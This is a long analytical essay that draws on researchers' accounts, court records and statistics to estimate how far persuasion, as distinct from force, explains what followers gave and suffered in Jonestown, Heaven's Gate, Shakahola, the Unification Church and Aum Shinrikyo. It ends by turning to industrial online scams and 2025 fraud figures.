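
Elizabeth Holmes mostly asked rich people for money they could afford to lose, while Jim Jones asked ordinary people for their wages, then their homes and years of their work, and finally their lives. On November 18, 1978, Jones and 908 others died at Jonestown. About a third of the dead were children, and armed guards surrounded the adults, yet many people remember the deaths as a mass suicide and as proof that a persuasive enough speaker can get anything from his followers.

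Berdes, Spalatin and Smeeton (1979) wrote the US House of Representatives' official account of the deaths, *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy*. They interviewed 62 people, mostly former members, worried relatives, reporters and American officials, but Guyana's government would not let them question its officials. They concluded that Jones was "first and foremost a master of mind control". Their record of events is more useful than that conclusion, because scholars still dispute whether brainwashing exists.

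### What members gave and what they received

Jones founded the Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the mid-1950s. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the church brought black and white worshippers together while much of the country was still segregated. Jones also campaigned for the welfare of old people and the rehabilitation of alcoholics and drug addicts. He attracted several hundred people, but the Temple almost closed when he spent two years in Brazil in the early 1960s.

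In 1965 Jim Jones moved to Redwood Valley in northern California, partly because he had read that the area would be safe in a nuclear war. Alternative Considerations, a website about Peoples Temple, estimates that the Temple had 200 to 300 members at the time and cites a count of only 86 who arrived with him.

The Temple then grew quickly and opened churches in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Some recruits were young, white and college-educated, and came from the civil rights and anti-war movements. Many of them later became leaders in Jonestown, according to *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ* in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements. Elderly people, most of them black and from poor parts of San Francisco, were a larger group. Berdes and colleagues found that they felt accepted and cared for in the Temple as they had not been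 before, and preferred even the harsh life in Jonestown to the housing they had left.

| Stage | Size | What members gave | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, to 1965 | Several hundred at most | Time and offerings | An integrated church and help for people in need |
| California, 1965–1977 | About 5,000 with membership cards | Up to a quarter of their income, property, political work and signed confessions | Care, company and a cause |
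| Guyana, mainly 1977–1978 | About 1,000 | Full-time labour, pension cheques, control over their children and obedience | Food, housing and a place in a community that promised racial equality |

The Temple's leaders gave a figure of 16,000 to 20,000 people. Alternative Considerations finds this believable only as a count of everyone who ever walked in, including those who left before the first service was over. Between 4,800 and 5,000 people gave their details for a membership card, just over 2,000 filled out forms to move to Guyana, and about 1,000 were there in November 1978. All these figures include children. So about one visitor in 16 to 20 ended up in Guyana, and most of the adults among them had already agreed to several smaller demands.

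Berdes and colleagues estimate that Jones controlled about $12 million, or around $60 million in today's money. The unadjusted figure is about what a typical Ponzi scheme takes in. But Temple members had given their money away, so Jones could spend it on a project of his own. He had little interest in fancy cars or expensive houses, and chose a settlement in the jungle.

His followers' time may have been more useful to Jones than their money. In San Francisco he could send hundreds of people to a rally, or have them stuff envelopes and answer phones for a political campaign. Mayor George Moscone gave him a senior post at the city's Housing Authority. When a newspaper prepared a critical story, the Temple could produce letters of support from the mayor, the state's lieutenant governor and the head of the city's schools. US customs officers investigating whether the Temple was shipping guns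 to Guyana were unusually cautious because of Jones's connections.

Jones won most of this influence by persuasion, though threats helped him keep it. Temple members broke into the homes of defectors and telephoned reporters' families to frighten them. In 1972 the *San Francisco Examiner* dropped the second half of an eight-part series about him after members picketed its offices and the Temple threatened to sue.

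### How commitment grew by steps

The Temple increased its demands gradually, and nobody agreed to die in Guyana when they joined. A newcomer might attend a service, then give some money, then promise a share of every pay cheque. By the time Jones asked for a house, the member had already agreed to many smaller requests.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. People who have done a small favour for a cause may start to think of themselves as its supporters.

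A house is a much bigger sacrifice than a lawn sign, and unlike the experiment's requests, each of the Temple's demands made leaving harder. A member who had signed over a house had nowhere else to live, and one whose friends all belonged to the Temple would lose them by leaving. Jones also had members sign false confessions to theft and other acts, and sometimes blank pages that the Temple could fill in later. Members signed as a show of trust, but the Temple released the documents to discredit people who left. A member who had been persuaded to sign had reason to fear Jones even after they stopped believing him.

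Informers made it dangerous to express doubt. Jones kept a file card on each member and sometimes used the cards to pretend he had learned their secrets by mystical means. He also told trusted aides to criticise him in front of other members and see who reported it. According to Berdes and colleagues, children turned in their parents and spouses informed on each other. At public meetings, members had to confess their faults, and Jones decided whether to be lenient or harsh. Punishments included humiliation and severe beatings.

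Such a system can make a group look much more devoted than it is. Suppose 900 people live together and 600 of them doubt their leader, but each will speak up only if others seem likely to agree. If any critical remark might be a test of loyalty, nobody makes one, and each of the 600 may think that almost everyone else believes in the leader.

The move to Guyana made this control much tighter. Jones left in the summer of 1977, just before *New West* magazine published an exposé, and most of his active followers ended up there. Temple staff took newcomers' passports and money. The airstrip was six miles away through the jungle, and local officials complained that they had no authority inside the settlement. Residents got their news mainly from Jones, who could invent it.

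In September 1977 Jones staged what the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline* calls a "six-day siege", in which residents believed they were under attack. Carter (2006), who lived in Jonestown and survived, writes in *Murder or Suicide* that Jones had gunshots fired into the community to make the danger seem real. Carter recalls that during the siege Jones twice asked about 700 people who was willing to commit "revolutionary suicide", which meant dying as a political protest. Two people said yes the first time and three the next day.

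Jones kept preparing people for a collective death. Debbie Layton Blakey, who escaped in May 1978, swore in an affidavit that he was holding rehearsals for mass suicide. The rehearsals may have made the idea seem less shocking, and they gave residents a reason to think the next announcement would be another test of loyalty.

### November 17 and 18, 1978

Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, came to Jonestown after relatives of residents told him that the Temple was holding people there against their will. He arrived on November 17 with officials, journalists and four of the relatives. That evening he told about 900 residents that Jonestown seemed to be the best thing that had ever happened to many of those he had talked to. They stood and applauded for a long time. The same evening, one resident secretly passed a journalist a note asking to leave, and another asked an American diplomat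 for help.

By the next afternoon, about 15 people, fewer than 2% of the residents, had decided to leave with Ryan. The rest were not necessarily happy to stay. Anyone who wanted to go had to say so in front of Jones and their neighbours, and some would have had to leave relatives behind. One family was already arguing over whether to go.

A Temple member attacked Ryan with a knife but failed to hurt him. Ryan's party then drove to the airstrip, where Temple gunmen opened fire. They killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing members, Patricia Parks, and wounded ten others. One of the gunmen had boarded a plane by pretending to be a defector.

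Back in Jonestown, Jones called everyone to the central pavilion. Berdes and colleagues estimate that the deaths began at about 5 p.m., before the gunmen returned to report what they had done.

The FBI has a recording of the meeting, but it leaves a lot out because Jones stopped and restarted the machine at least 80 times in 44 minutes, according to the notes to *1978 11 18 Death Tape Q042 Transcript* (1978). On the tape, Jones claims that soldiers will butcher the children if they survive. He invites anyone who disagrees to speak.

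Christine Miller argued against dying. She asked whether it was too late to move to Russia, an idea the Temple had considered before, and said that there was hope as long as people were alive and that the children deserved to live. Jones answered her several times, and others in the crowd turned on her. She did not win anyone over on the recording, and she died with the others. Later on the tape, Jones tells people to stop their "hysterics", so the crowd was not as calm as the phrase "mass suicide" suggests.

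Stanley Clayton and Odell Rhodes escaped that night and brought the news to the nearest town. About 87 members in Guyana survived, including the people who had left with Ryan and those elsewhere in the country.

### Suicide or murder

Nobody seriously argues that the young children chose to die. The exact number of children is uncertain, but *If you don’t love children, you don’t understand socialism*, an essay on the Temple's young people, counts 304 dead aged 17 or younger, including 190 under twelve.

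The dispute is about the adults. Carter returned two days later to help identify bodies and saw at least two dozen people with marks suggesting that someone had poisoned them by force. He says witnesses also saw people pulled from their seats. Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese pathologist who was the first doctor on the scene, examined about 200 bodies and also found such marks. But at different times he said that fewer than 20, about 70 and more than 180 bodies had them, and his samples disappeared after he handed them to an American official. Alternative Considerations' *The Forensic Investigation of Jonestown Conducted by Dr. Leslie Mootoo* accepts that some deaths were forced but judges him correct only "in some respects".

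Carter and Josef Dieckman each tried to work out how many people truly killed themselves. In *Murder vs. Suicide* (2006), Dieckman used a different method from Carter's and reached nearly the same answer. Both started from a total of 913, slightly more than the 909 Berdes and colleagues counted at the settlement.

| | Carter | Dieckman |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 246 | 279 |
| People of about 65 or older | 180 | 162 |
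| Other adults poisoned by force | 125 | 82 |
| Other adults without a real choice | 278 | 315 |
| Suicides | 84 | 75 |

The close agreement between Carter's and Dieckman's estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because both relied on fractions for which they had no data. Carter took the midpoint of two of Mootoo's numbers and then assumed that about three quarters of the remaining adults had no real choice. Dieckman assumed that half of the adults under 65 believed Jones's story about the soldiers, and later halved the remainder to account for people who feared punishment, thought the poisoning was another test or had just lost their children.

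The sociologist John R. Hall is more cautious. In a passage quoted in Alternative Considerations' *Should the deaths in Jonestown be considered as suicides or murders?*, he accepts that the armed guards implied coercion, but points out that they spoke of their own deaths in glorious terms and then died too. Only one woman, Christine Miller, objected at length, and nobody rushed forward to stop the deaths. The guards are the strongest evidence of willing deaths, since they had the guns. Miller's isolation is weaker evidence, because the recording has gaps and the residents had spent more than a year learning what happened to people who disagreed.

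### How many deaths persuasion could explain

Carter and Dieckman were asking a moral and legal question, and they reasonably considered a person who died because of a lie a murder victim. But lying is a form of persuasion, so the death of a person who died only because they believed Jones's story about the soldiers counts as a case of persuasion.

Persuasion could explain roughly 200 of the adult deaths. The upper limit is all of the adults, about 600 people, but that is far too high because it ignores the guards and the forced deaths. The lower figure comes from redoing Dieckman's calculation, but keeping the people who believed the lie and not assuming that everyone over 65 was helpless. He counted 634 adults. Removing the 35% he would class as forced leaves about 410, and halving that to account for fear, grief and misunderstanding leaves about 200.

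Another estimate comes from members who were not under the watch of Jones's guards. Carter says about 300 full-time members were away from Jonestown on the last day, and two of them killed themselves. One was Sharon Amos, who was at the Temple's house in Guyana's capital and also killed her children. Two in 300 is less than 1%, about the same as the three in 700 who voted for death in September 1977. At 1%, persuasion would account for about six of the adult deaths in Jonestown.

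The 1% estimate may be too low, because the members elsewhere had not heard Jones's last speech or watched their neighbours die, and Jones had another 14 months after the vote to influence people. But the figure of 200 includes people who had lived among informers for over a year without their passports, and persuasion alone would not have kept all of them there. Persuasion alone probably explains well under 200 of the deaths, and perhaps only a handful.

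Persuasion did much more to get people to Guyana. The FBI investigated a complaint that Jones was holding a family's relatives there and found that the relatives had travelled voluntarily. Hundreds of adults gave up their homes and moved there because they trusted Jones's account of the place. They had not agreed to die, and many would presumably have refused to go if they had known what life there was like.

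Jones also had to persuade the guards, because a leader with no loyal followers cannot force anyone to do anything. With a few dozen armed believers, he can control hundreds of doubters. Madoff similarly reached thousands of victims through a few fund managers, though the managers didn't know they were deceiving their clients, while Jones's gunmen knew what they were doing.

### Thirty-nine deaths without guards

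Heaven's Gate is a better test of what persuasion can do without force. Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Lu Nettles founded the group in the 1970s and taught that people who gave up human attachments could leave Earth aboard a spacecraft. Nettles died in 1985. In March 1997, Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house near San Diego, believing that a spacecraft was travelling with a comet then visible in the sky.

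The Heaven's Gate members who killed themselves were all adults, and nobody was guarding them. Many recorded cheerful farewell messages. They lived under strict rules and had little contact with their families, but members could leave, and most eventually did. At least two former members later killed themselves to follow the others, without anyone there to force them.

The group had perhaps 200 followers at its height in the mid-1970s, so the 38 were about a fifth of them. Many of the 38 had stayed for about twenty years, while people with doubts left. A leader who lets doubters go will end up with a small group of very committed people, and their devotion is weak evidence of how well he could persuade a random stranger. The Temple kept its doubters from leaving, so Jonestown was much larger but needed guards.

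### Shakahola

Paul Mackenzie, a Kenyan preacher, reached people through television as well as in church. After the authorities closed his church in the coastal town of Malindi in 2019, he moved to the nearby Shakahola forest. He told his followers to starve themselves and their children so that they would reach heaven before the world ended. Agnes Jumba, a follower, testified in June 2026 that she had taken her child to Shakahola knowing there were no schools there, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

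Police began finding bodies in April 2023. The Straits Times' *Kenyan cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* (2026) reports that Kenya's human rights commission counted 448 in the forest. Prosecutors also accuse Mackenzie of ordering 52 deaths in a village 30 km away. He has pleaded not guilty in that case.

Mackenzie denied forcing anyone to starve, but in October 2026 the High Court convicted him and 28 accomplices of murdering 190 children and one adult. The judge, Diana Kavedza, found that accomplices had beaten and tied up people who tried to break the fast, and had locked up children who took food or water. On November 6 she sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison and the accomplices to between 10 and 160 years.

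Another court tried the deaths of 123 adults as manslaughter. On November 27 it convicted Mackenzie and 29 others, including his wife, and acquitted 60 people, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026). Prosecutors plan to appeal the acquittals, and Mackenzie's lawyers plan to appeal his convictions. One defence lawyer asked why one person should be responsible for "the individual choices of others".

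The manslaughter court found that Mackenzie had persuaded his followers to join a suicide pact, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026). The 123 deaths are an upper limit on how many adult deaths in that case persuasion can explain, because people who fast have days to change their minds, and the beatings suggest that some did. If persuasion did explain all 123, this would be one of the largest known cases of adults dying because of what someone told them. The verdicts so far cover 314 deaths, and at least 190 of those were children, whom Mackenzie did not need to persuade once their parents had obeyed him.

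### The three groups compared

| | Peoples Temple | Heaven's Gate | Shakahola |
|---|---|---|---|
| What followers gave | Labour, homes, about $12 million in assets and 909 lives at Jonestown, including Jones's | Families, careers and 39 lives, including Applewhite's | Homes, their children's lives and their own; 448 bodies in the forest |
| How many, and out of how many | About 1,000 moved to Guyana, of 16,000 to 20,000 who ever visited | 38 died, of perhaps 200 at the group's height | Hundreds moved to the forest; the size of Mackenzie's audience is unknown |
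| Help besides persuasion | Isolation, informers, beatings and armed guards | Strict rules and separation from family, but no guards | Isolation, beatings and confinement |
| Duration and end | About 24 years, until Jones had Ryan killed | More than 20 years, until the members ended it | About four years in the forest, until police found the bodies |
| What the leader could do | Influence a city's politics, build a settlement and order killings | Very little outside the group | Control life and death inside the settlement |

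Jones had the most power over his followers in Guyana, but he had more influence over outsiders in San Francisco. His members there could still go home at night, and politicians wanted their help because they had jobs, votes and neighbours. In Guyana, they could do little for him except farm, write letters and guard one another. He used some of them to kill a congressman, and within hours nearly all his followers there were dead.

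## How many people cults recruit and keep, and what followers have been used for

Jim Jones could fill a rally or have a congressman killed because people had joined the Peoples Temple and stayed. The Temple's own figures give only a rough idea of how many of the people it approached joined and stayed. A much better count exists for the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its members believed that Moon was the Messiah, and many let him choose whom they would marry.

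In the 1970s Moon's young followers became a familiar sight on Western streets, selling flowers and inviting strangers to meetings. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) describes a survey of just over 1,000 Americans in which only 3% had not heard of Moon and only 1% admired him. Many parents could not understand why a son or daughter with good prospects would follow him, and concluded that the church must be brainwashing people.

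### A thousand workshop guests

Eileen Barker, the sociologist who pointed out the problems with the word "cult", describes in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) how she studied why people joined the church. The church offered her access, but she needed about two years to get it on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members from which to choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and to similar people who had never joined. Her book on the project, *The Making of a Moonie*, appeared in 1984.

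The most useful part of Barker's study tracked more than 1,000 people who signed up for a residential workshop in or near London in 1979. The first workshop lasted two days. According to The Spectator's 1984 review of the book, members flattered guests heavily and never left them alone. Someone in Liverpool, for example, told Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

The table shows what happened to every 1,000 guests, in round numbers.

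| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Visited a centre at least once | More than 8,000 |
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 |
| Still full-time members after one year | 50 |
| Still full-time members after two years | 40 |

The Spectator gives the figures for joining and for membership after two years. The one-year figure comes from *The Market for Martyrs* (2006), in which the economist Laurence Iannaccone summarises the study. He also reports that fewer than one in 200 of the people who ever visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. If 40 people remained, more than 8,000 must have visited.

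So the church lost 90% of its guests almost at once and most of the rest within two years. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, indignant listeners called in. One, who chaired a group for worried relatives, said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because most of those hundreds had left. A group that gains 100 members a year but loses half its existing members each year will level off at about 200.

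*Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a set of reading notes on an internet forum, makes the same argument about cults in general, which would have taken over the world long ago if people didn't leave. If the British church's 150 members and all their recruits had each brought in one person a year and nobody had left, the church would have outgrown the country's population within 19 years. The argument shows that no cult has combined steady recruitment with high retention, but a group can also stay small because few people join.

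Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at around the same time, and about nine of them joined. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. Galanter also found that guests who stayed for much of the programme and then left had accepted the church's teachings almost as fully as the joiners, but had closer ties to people outside it.

### Friends before beliefs

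John Lofland and Rodney Stark had noticed the importance of such ties when the American branch of the church was tiny. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they disguised its name and described how its first 21 converts had joined. They watched the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and people who had shown interest but not joined.

They concluded that conversion required seven conditions, each of which reduced the number of possible converts. The person had to feel serious tension in their life, look to religion for an answer, be dissatisfied with the religions they knew and meet the group at a turning point, such as a divorce or a move to a new city. They then had to form a close bond with a member, have weak ties to outsiders or lose them, and spend a lot of time with the group. Someone who met only the first six conditions might sincerely profess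 the faith but would do little for it.

The model was based on only 21 converts, and nobody in a comparison group met all seven conditions by chance, so it fitted its own data too easily. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, Greil and Rudy (1984) tested it against ten case studies of different groups. Several conditions did not hold up, but they singled out two that did, close bonds with members and intensive contact with them.

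The church came to recruit through friendship without having planned to. Its missionary, Young Oon Kim, began with lectures and press releases, and her group later tried radio advertisements and public meetings. According to Iannaccone, none of these converted anyone. Her first three converts were neighbouring housewives, one of whom had rented her a room. Some of their husbands and the husbands' workmates followed. When Lofland and Stark arrived, the group had not converted any strangers.

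Investors joined WinCapita in much the same way, on the word of someone they knew. But recruiters can also start with strangers. The British workshops drew in people whom members had met on the street, and used a weekend of close company to create the bond. By Barker's figures, the church had to host 25 weekend guests for each one who was still there two years later.

### The brainwashing dispute

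The word "brainwashing" dates from the 1950s, when it described how Chinese and Korean communists got false confessions out of prisoners of war. The captors starved their prisoners, kept them awake, and often tortured them. In the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others used the word for the recruitment methods of new religions, which did not usually lock anyone up. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson calls these later accounts "second generation" theories, in which psychological coercion replaces physical force.

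Because of the theory, some parents paid tens of thousands of dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult members and held them until they gave up their faith. The usual justification was that the church's techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse.

Barker's numbers are strong evidence against both claims, since nine in ten guests did not join and most of those who did later left of their own accord. She also reports that a large majority of the first generation of children raised in the movement have left it, which suggests that even years of immersion don't fix a person's beliefs permanently.

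Iannaccone reports that Barker found no sign that the church kidnapped or confined recruits or deprived them of sleep. Psychological tests did not show that converts were unusually weak or disturbed, and in the West they were mostly young, educated and middle-class. In *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker adds that defenders of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who had just spent days with someone whose job was to convince them that they had been brainwashed. Deprogrammed members described their old groups much more harshly than people who had left freely.

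Richardson suspects that the theory was popular partly because it suited almost everyone. Parents did not have to ask why their child had wanted to leave home, former members did not have to feel foolish, and only the unpopular group got the blame. Even if that helps explain the theory's popularity, the theory could still be true.

Defenders of the theory reply that a technique can be powerful without working on everyone. Some find even 4% impressive. They point out that only about 1% of the audience at the preacher Billy Graham's meetings came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and those people then went home to their jobs. But Graham's audience had only turned up for an evening, while the workshop guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church. Visitors to the church's centres are a closer match to Graham's audience, and fewer than 0.5% of them were members two years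 later, though those who were had given up far more than Graham's converts.

A better reply is that the refusals reveal little about the people who stayed. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in 1998 that brainwashing serves to keep members rather than recruit them, by making it too painful to leave. A person might join freely and find three years later that their friends, home, marriage and hope of salvation all depend on the group.

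Half of the people who joined left within a year, but only about a fifth of the remaining 50 left in the second year. We can't tell from these figures whether the group's hold on people tightened with time or the doubters left first and the rest were happy.

Members of the British church could walk out, and most did, whereas Jones kept his followers' passports and posted guards. A weekend of lectures can't take away a person's will, but some groups have trapped people who first came willingly. Persuasion and friendship seem enough to explain why most of Barker's long-term members stayed.

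### Aum Shinrikyo's followers and money

The British members mostly sold flowers and looked for more members. Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher in Tokyo, had followers who would do much more for him. In 1984, after being convicted of selling fake medicine, he founded the group that became Aum Shinrikyo. He claimed he could levitate and predicted a catastrophic war that his followers would survive.

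By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. It also claimed tens of thousands in Russia, though many of them had probably done little more than attend a meeting or listen to its radio programme. More than 1,000 of the Japanese members were "renunciates", who gave the group everything they owned, cut themselves off from their families and worked for it full-time.

Asahara persuaded some people to devote their lives to him, but he did badly with the general public. In February 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost. Asahara got only 1,783 votes in his district, even though people could vote for him without giving anything up.

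Aum's income came from renunciates' property, fees for courses and rituals, and businesses such as computer shops, where members provided cheap labour. Estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion, but nobody audited it, and some of it was land that might have been hard to sell. After a court declared Aum bankrupt in 1996, the victims of its crimes got only about 40% of what it owed them. Either the $1 billion estimate was too high or much of the money had been spent or hidden.

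Aum also attracted scientists and doctors. Hideo Murai, who ran its science projects, had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company. Seiichi Endo had been a graduate student in virology, Masami Tsuchiya had left a doctoral programme in chemistry, and Ikuo Hayashi was a heart surgeon. Asahara offered them mystical experiences that they had not found elsewhere. He also gave the researchers laboratories and a lot of money at an age when most scientists are still assisting someone else.

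### What Aum's experts achieved

The court that sentenced Asahara to death in 2004 found that he had dreamed of ruling Japan. By a common estimate, Aum spent about $30 million on chemical weapons and had about 80 people working on them. It built a factory to produce nerve gas by the ton, but the factory never worked as planned. It also tried to make 1,000 assault rifles but finished only one. Its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

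The group did make smaller amounts of nerve gas. In June 1994, members released some in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against Aum. Eight people died, one of them years later. On March 20, 1995, five members released the gas on trains in the Tokyo subway. They killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and injured about 6,000. The subway attack was one of the worst crimes in modern Japanese history, but it was far too small to bring down a government.

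Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed several imprisoned members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study of Aum. They found that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons projects but distorted how members carried them out and judged their progress. Asahara could order a factory without convincing a board, but because his followers believed he was enlightened, nobody was in a good position to tell him a plan was foolish.

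Asahara also seems to have given people important jobs as much for their devotion as for their competence. Endo stayed in charge of biological work despite repeated failures. Secrecy made this worse. Only trusted senior members could know what the projects were for, so most of the group's educated members could not help, and neither could outside experts who might have spotted mistakes. Aum could use only people who believed in Asahara, while a company that wants a factory can hire people who have built one before.

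Aum might have killed many more people under a more patient leader who listened to his chemists. It was one of very few private groups to have made nerve gas at all, and it ran out of time.

### What protected Aum and what stopped it

Aum became a legally recognised religious corporation in August 1989, which gave it tax advantages and made the police reluctant to interfere. That November, members murdered a lawyer who represented worried parents, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, and his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in the family's apartment but did not pursue the group seriously. After the attack in Matsumoto, they focused on a local man whose wife was among the most badly injured victims. Japan's police forces are organised by prefecture, so nobody was responsible for connecting complaints from different parts of the country.

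By the end of 1994 investigators had found traces of nerve gas chemicals near Aum's main compound, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day. In February 1995 members abducted and killed the brother of a woman who was trying to leave the group. Police planned large raids for March 22. Asahara's followers attacked the subway two days earlier, apparently to distract the police, but the raids went ahead. Police arrested Asahara in May, and Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in 2018.

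Aum got most of its members and its first money through persuasion alone, but it later used force as well. It confined and drugged some members, and in 1989 it killed one who wanted to leave. Aum's scientists had more freedom than most members, and some appear to have believed in Asahara until well after their arrests. Successor groups still have more than 1,000 members in Japan.

### Decades of donations in Japan

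A group that only wants its followers' money can last much longer. The Unification Church sent its first missionaries to Japan in the late 1950s, and Japan became its largest source of funds. Recruiters told people that their misfortunes came from ancestors suffering in the spirit world, and that donating money or buying expensive objects such as vases could help. Barker mentions a former members' website alleging that the church sold houses in the spirit world for 1.6 million yen each.

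These claims frightened people, but they count as persuasion here because the fear depended entirely on belief. The church had no power over anyone's dead grandparents, whereas Jones could carry out his threats. Some donors also described hours of pressure from several members at once, which is harder to classify.

This kind of fundraising avoids the problems that ended Madoff's fraud and Theranos. A donor who pays to relieve an ancestor's suffering has no account to withdraw from and no way to check whether the payment worked.

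In January 2014, 49,103 of the movement's 115,862 worshippers worldwide were in Japan, according to figures from one of its conferences that a member passed on to Barker. A network of Japanese lawyers has counted complaints from 1987 to 2021 worth about 123.7 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. Total donations must have been much higher, since satisfied donors would not have complained.

The church's fundraising was publicly known, but the church had friends in the governing party, and for decades the government did not seek to dissolve it. In July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami shot and killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe. Yamagami's mother had given the church about 100 million yen and gone bankrupt, and he blamed Abe for supporting the church. The killing made the church a national scandal, and in October 2023 the government asked a court to dissolve it.

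The Tokyo District Court agreed in March 2025 and found losses of about 20.4 billion yen. SETN (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports that more than 1,500 people were harmed, an average of around 13 million yen each, or nearly $90,000. That is close to what investors paid into the median Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' sample. But the court counted people with documented losses, who had probably given far more than most members.

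The Tokyo High Court upheld the order to dissolve the church in March 2026, and the Supreme Court made it final on June 22. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reports that the judges found the church had solicited large donations in an organised way for many years, and held that dissolving it did not violate religious freedom. Kobe Shimbun (2026) reports that a liquidator is now using the church's assets to repay donors. The order removes the church's legal status and tax exemption, but believers can still meet.

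It does not stop them from giving, either. In August, Kim (2026) reported in the Korean magazine Sisa Journal that the church was still guiding Japanese members on how to donate. The headline quotes an appeal for devotion in order to free "True Mother", the movement's name for Moon's widow, Hak Ja Han, whom South Korean authorities arrested in 2025.

### Many followers or devoted ones

The more a leader asks of people, the fewer of them agree.

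| Group | How many people | What each gave |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian schemes, 1996–97 | About 2.3 million | Savings, in the hope of a profit |
| Unification Church in Japan, 2014 | About 49,000 worshippers | Donations, sometimes ruinous ones |
| Aum's renunciates, 1995 | More than 1,000 | All their property and full-time work |
| Unification Church in Britain, around 1979 | Fewer than 150 | Full-time work, often for only a year or two |
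| Aum's chemical weapons staff | About 80 | Secret and often criminal work |
| Heaven's Gate, 1997 | 38 followers | Their lives |

The groups differed in many other ways, so the table doesn't prove that bigger demands caused the smaller numbers. But numbers also fell as demands grew within single groups. Each step in Barker's funnel required more of people than the one before, and fewer took it.

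A few devoted followers can still bring in more money than a crowd of visitors. Suppose 8,000 people visit a centre and half of them put $20 in a collection box, which raises $80,000. If 40 of the visitors become full-time members and each makes $50 a day selling flowers, they raise $600,000 in a year of 300 working days. Even after paying to feed and house them, the group makes much more from these members than from the collection box.

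For other purposes, such as winning elections, a large number of supporters is more useful than a small devoted group, because forty devoted members still have only 40 votes. Asahara's followers could not win him a seat in parliament. Jones had real influence in San Francisco because he could send hundreds of people to help politicians who already had supporters of their own.

It is hard to build a following that is both large and devoted, because devotion takes so much personal attention. If recruiting one member takes 25 weekends of hospitality, a small group can win only a few people at a time, and its members can't earn money while they are hosting. Ponzi schemes grew much faster because investors only had to believe they would be paid.

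Iannaccone argues that suicide attacks are rare because hardly any extremist groups would benefit from them, not because volunteers are scarce. Such attacks need very few people, and many groups could find them. Aum likewise needed only five people to release the gas in the subway. Recruiting is much harder for a leader who wants to build something difficult. If fewer than one visitor in 200 stays for two years, and chemists are no easier to win over than anyone else, a group would have to attract more than 2,000 chemists to keep ten for that long.

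## Scams run as an industry, and scams run by AI

The Unification Church spent most of its effort at weekend workshops on guests who never joined. Online scammers have a similar problem, because almost everyone they contact ignores them. Criminal gangs have dealt with this by putting huge numbers of people to work. Few of these workers could have run a fraud like Madoff's or a cult like Jones's, yet by one estimate the gangs in the Mekong region of South-East Asia take about $44 billion a year, more than twice the principal that Madoff's customers lost over decades.

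### What victims reported in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The average loss was $20,699, but that figure covers very different crimes.

| Type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
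|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |
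| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,370 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a boss, supplier or lawyer and gets someone to send a payment to the wrong account. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or other details.

These are losses reported by victims, so they are closer to a net take than to the paper values of a Ponzi scheme. They leave out victims who never complained, and they don't show how many people got a scam message and deleted it.

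Extortion doesn't rely on persuasion alone, because its victims pay to stop a threat. It drew more complaints than investment fraud but brought in less than 2% as much money. People seem to have given far more to scammers they trusted than to those who threatened them, though shame keeps some extortion victims from reporting, and a stranger's threat over the internet is much weaker than an armed guard's.

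Reported losses to investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025. The number of complaints rose almost as fast, so the average loss barely changed. Either scammers reached more people or more victims complained, but there is little sign that scammers got better at extracting money from each victim.

### Workers who cannot leave

About $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses came from fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI attributes these scams largely to organised gangs in South-East Asia that use forced labour.

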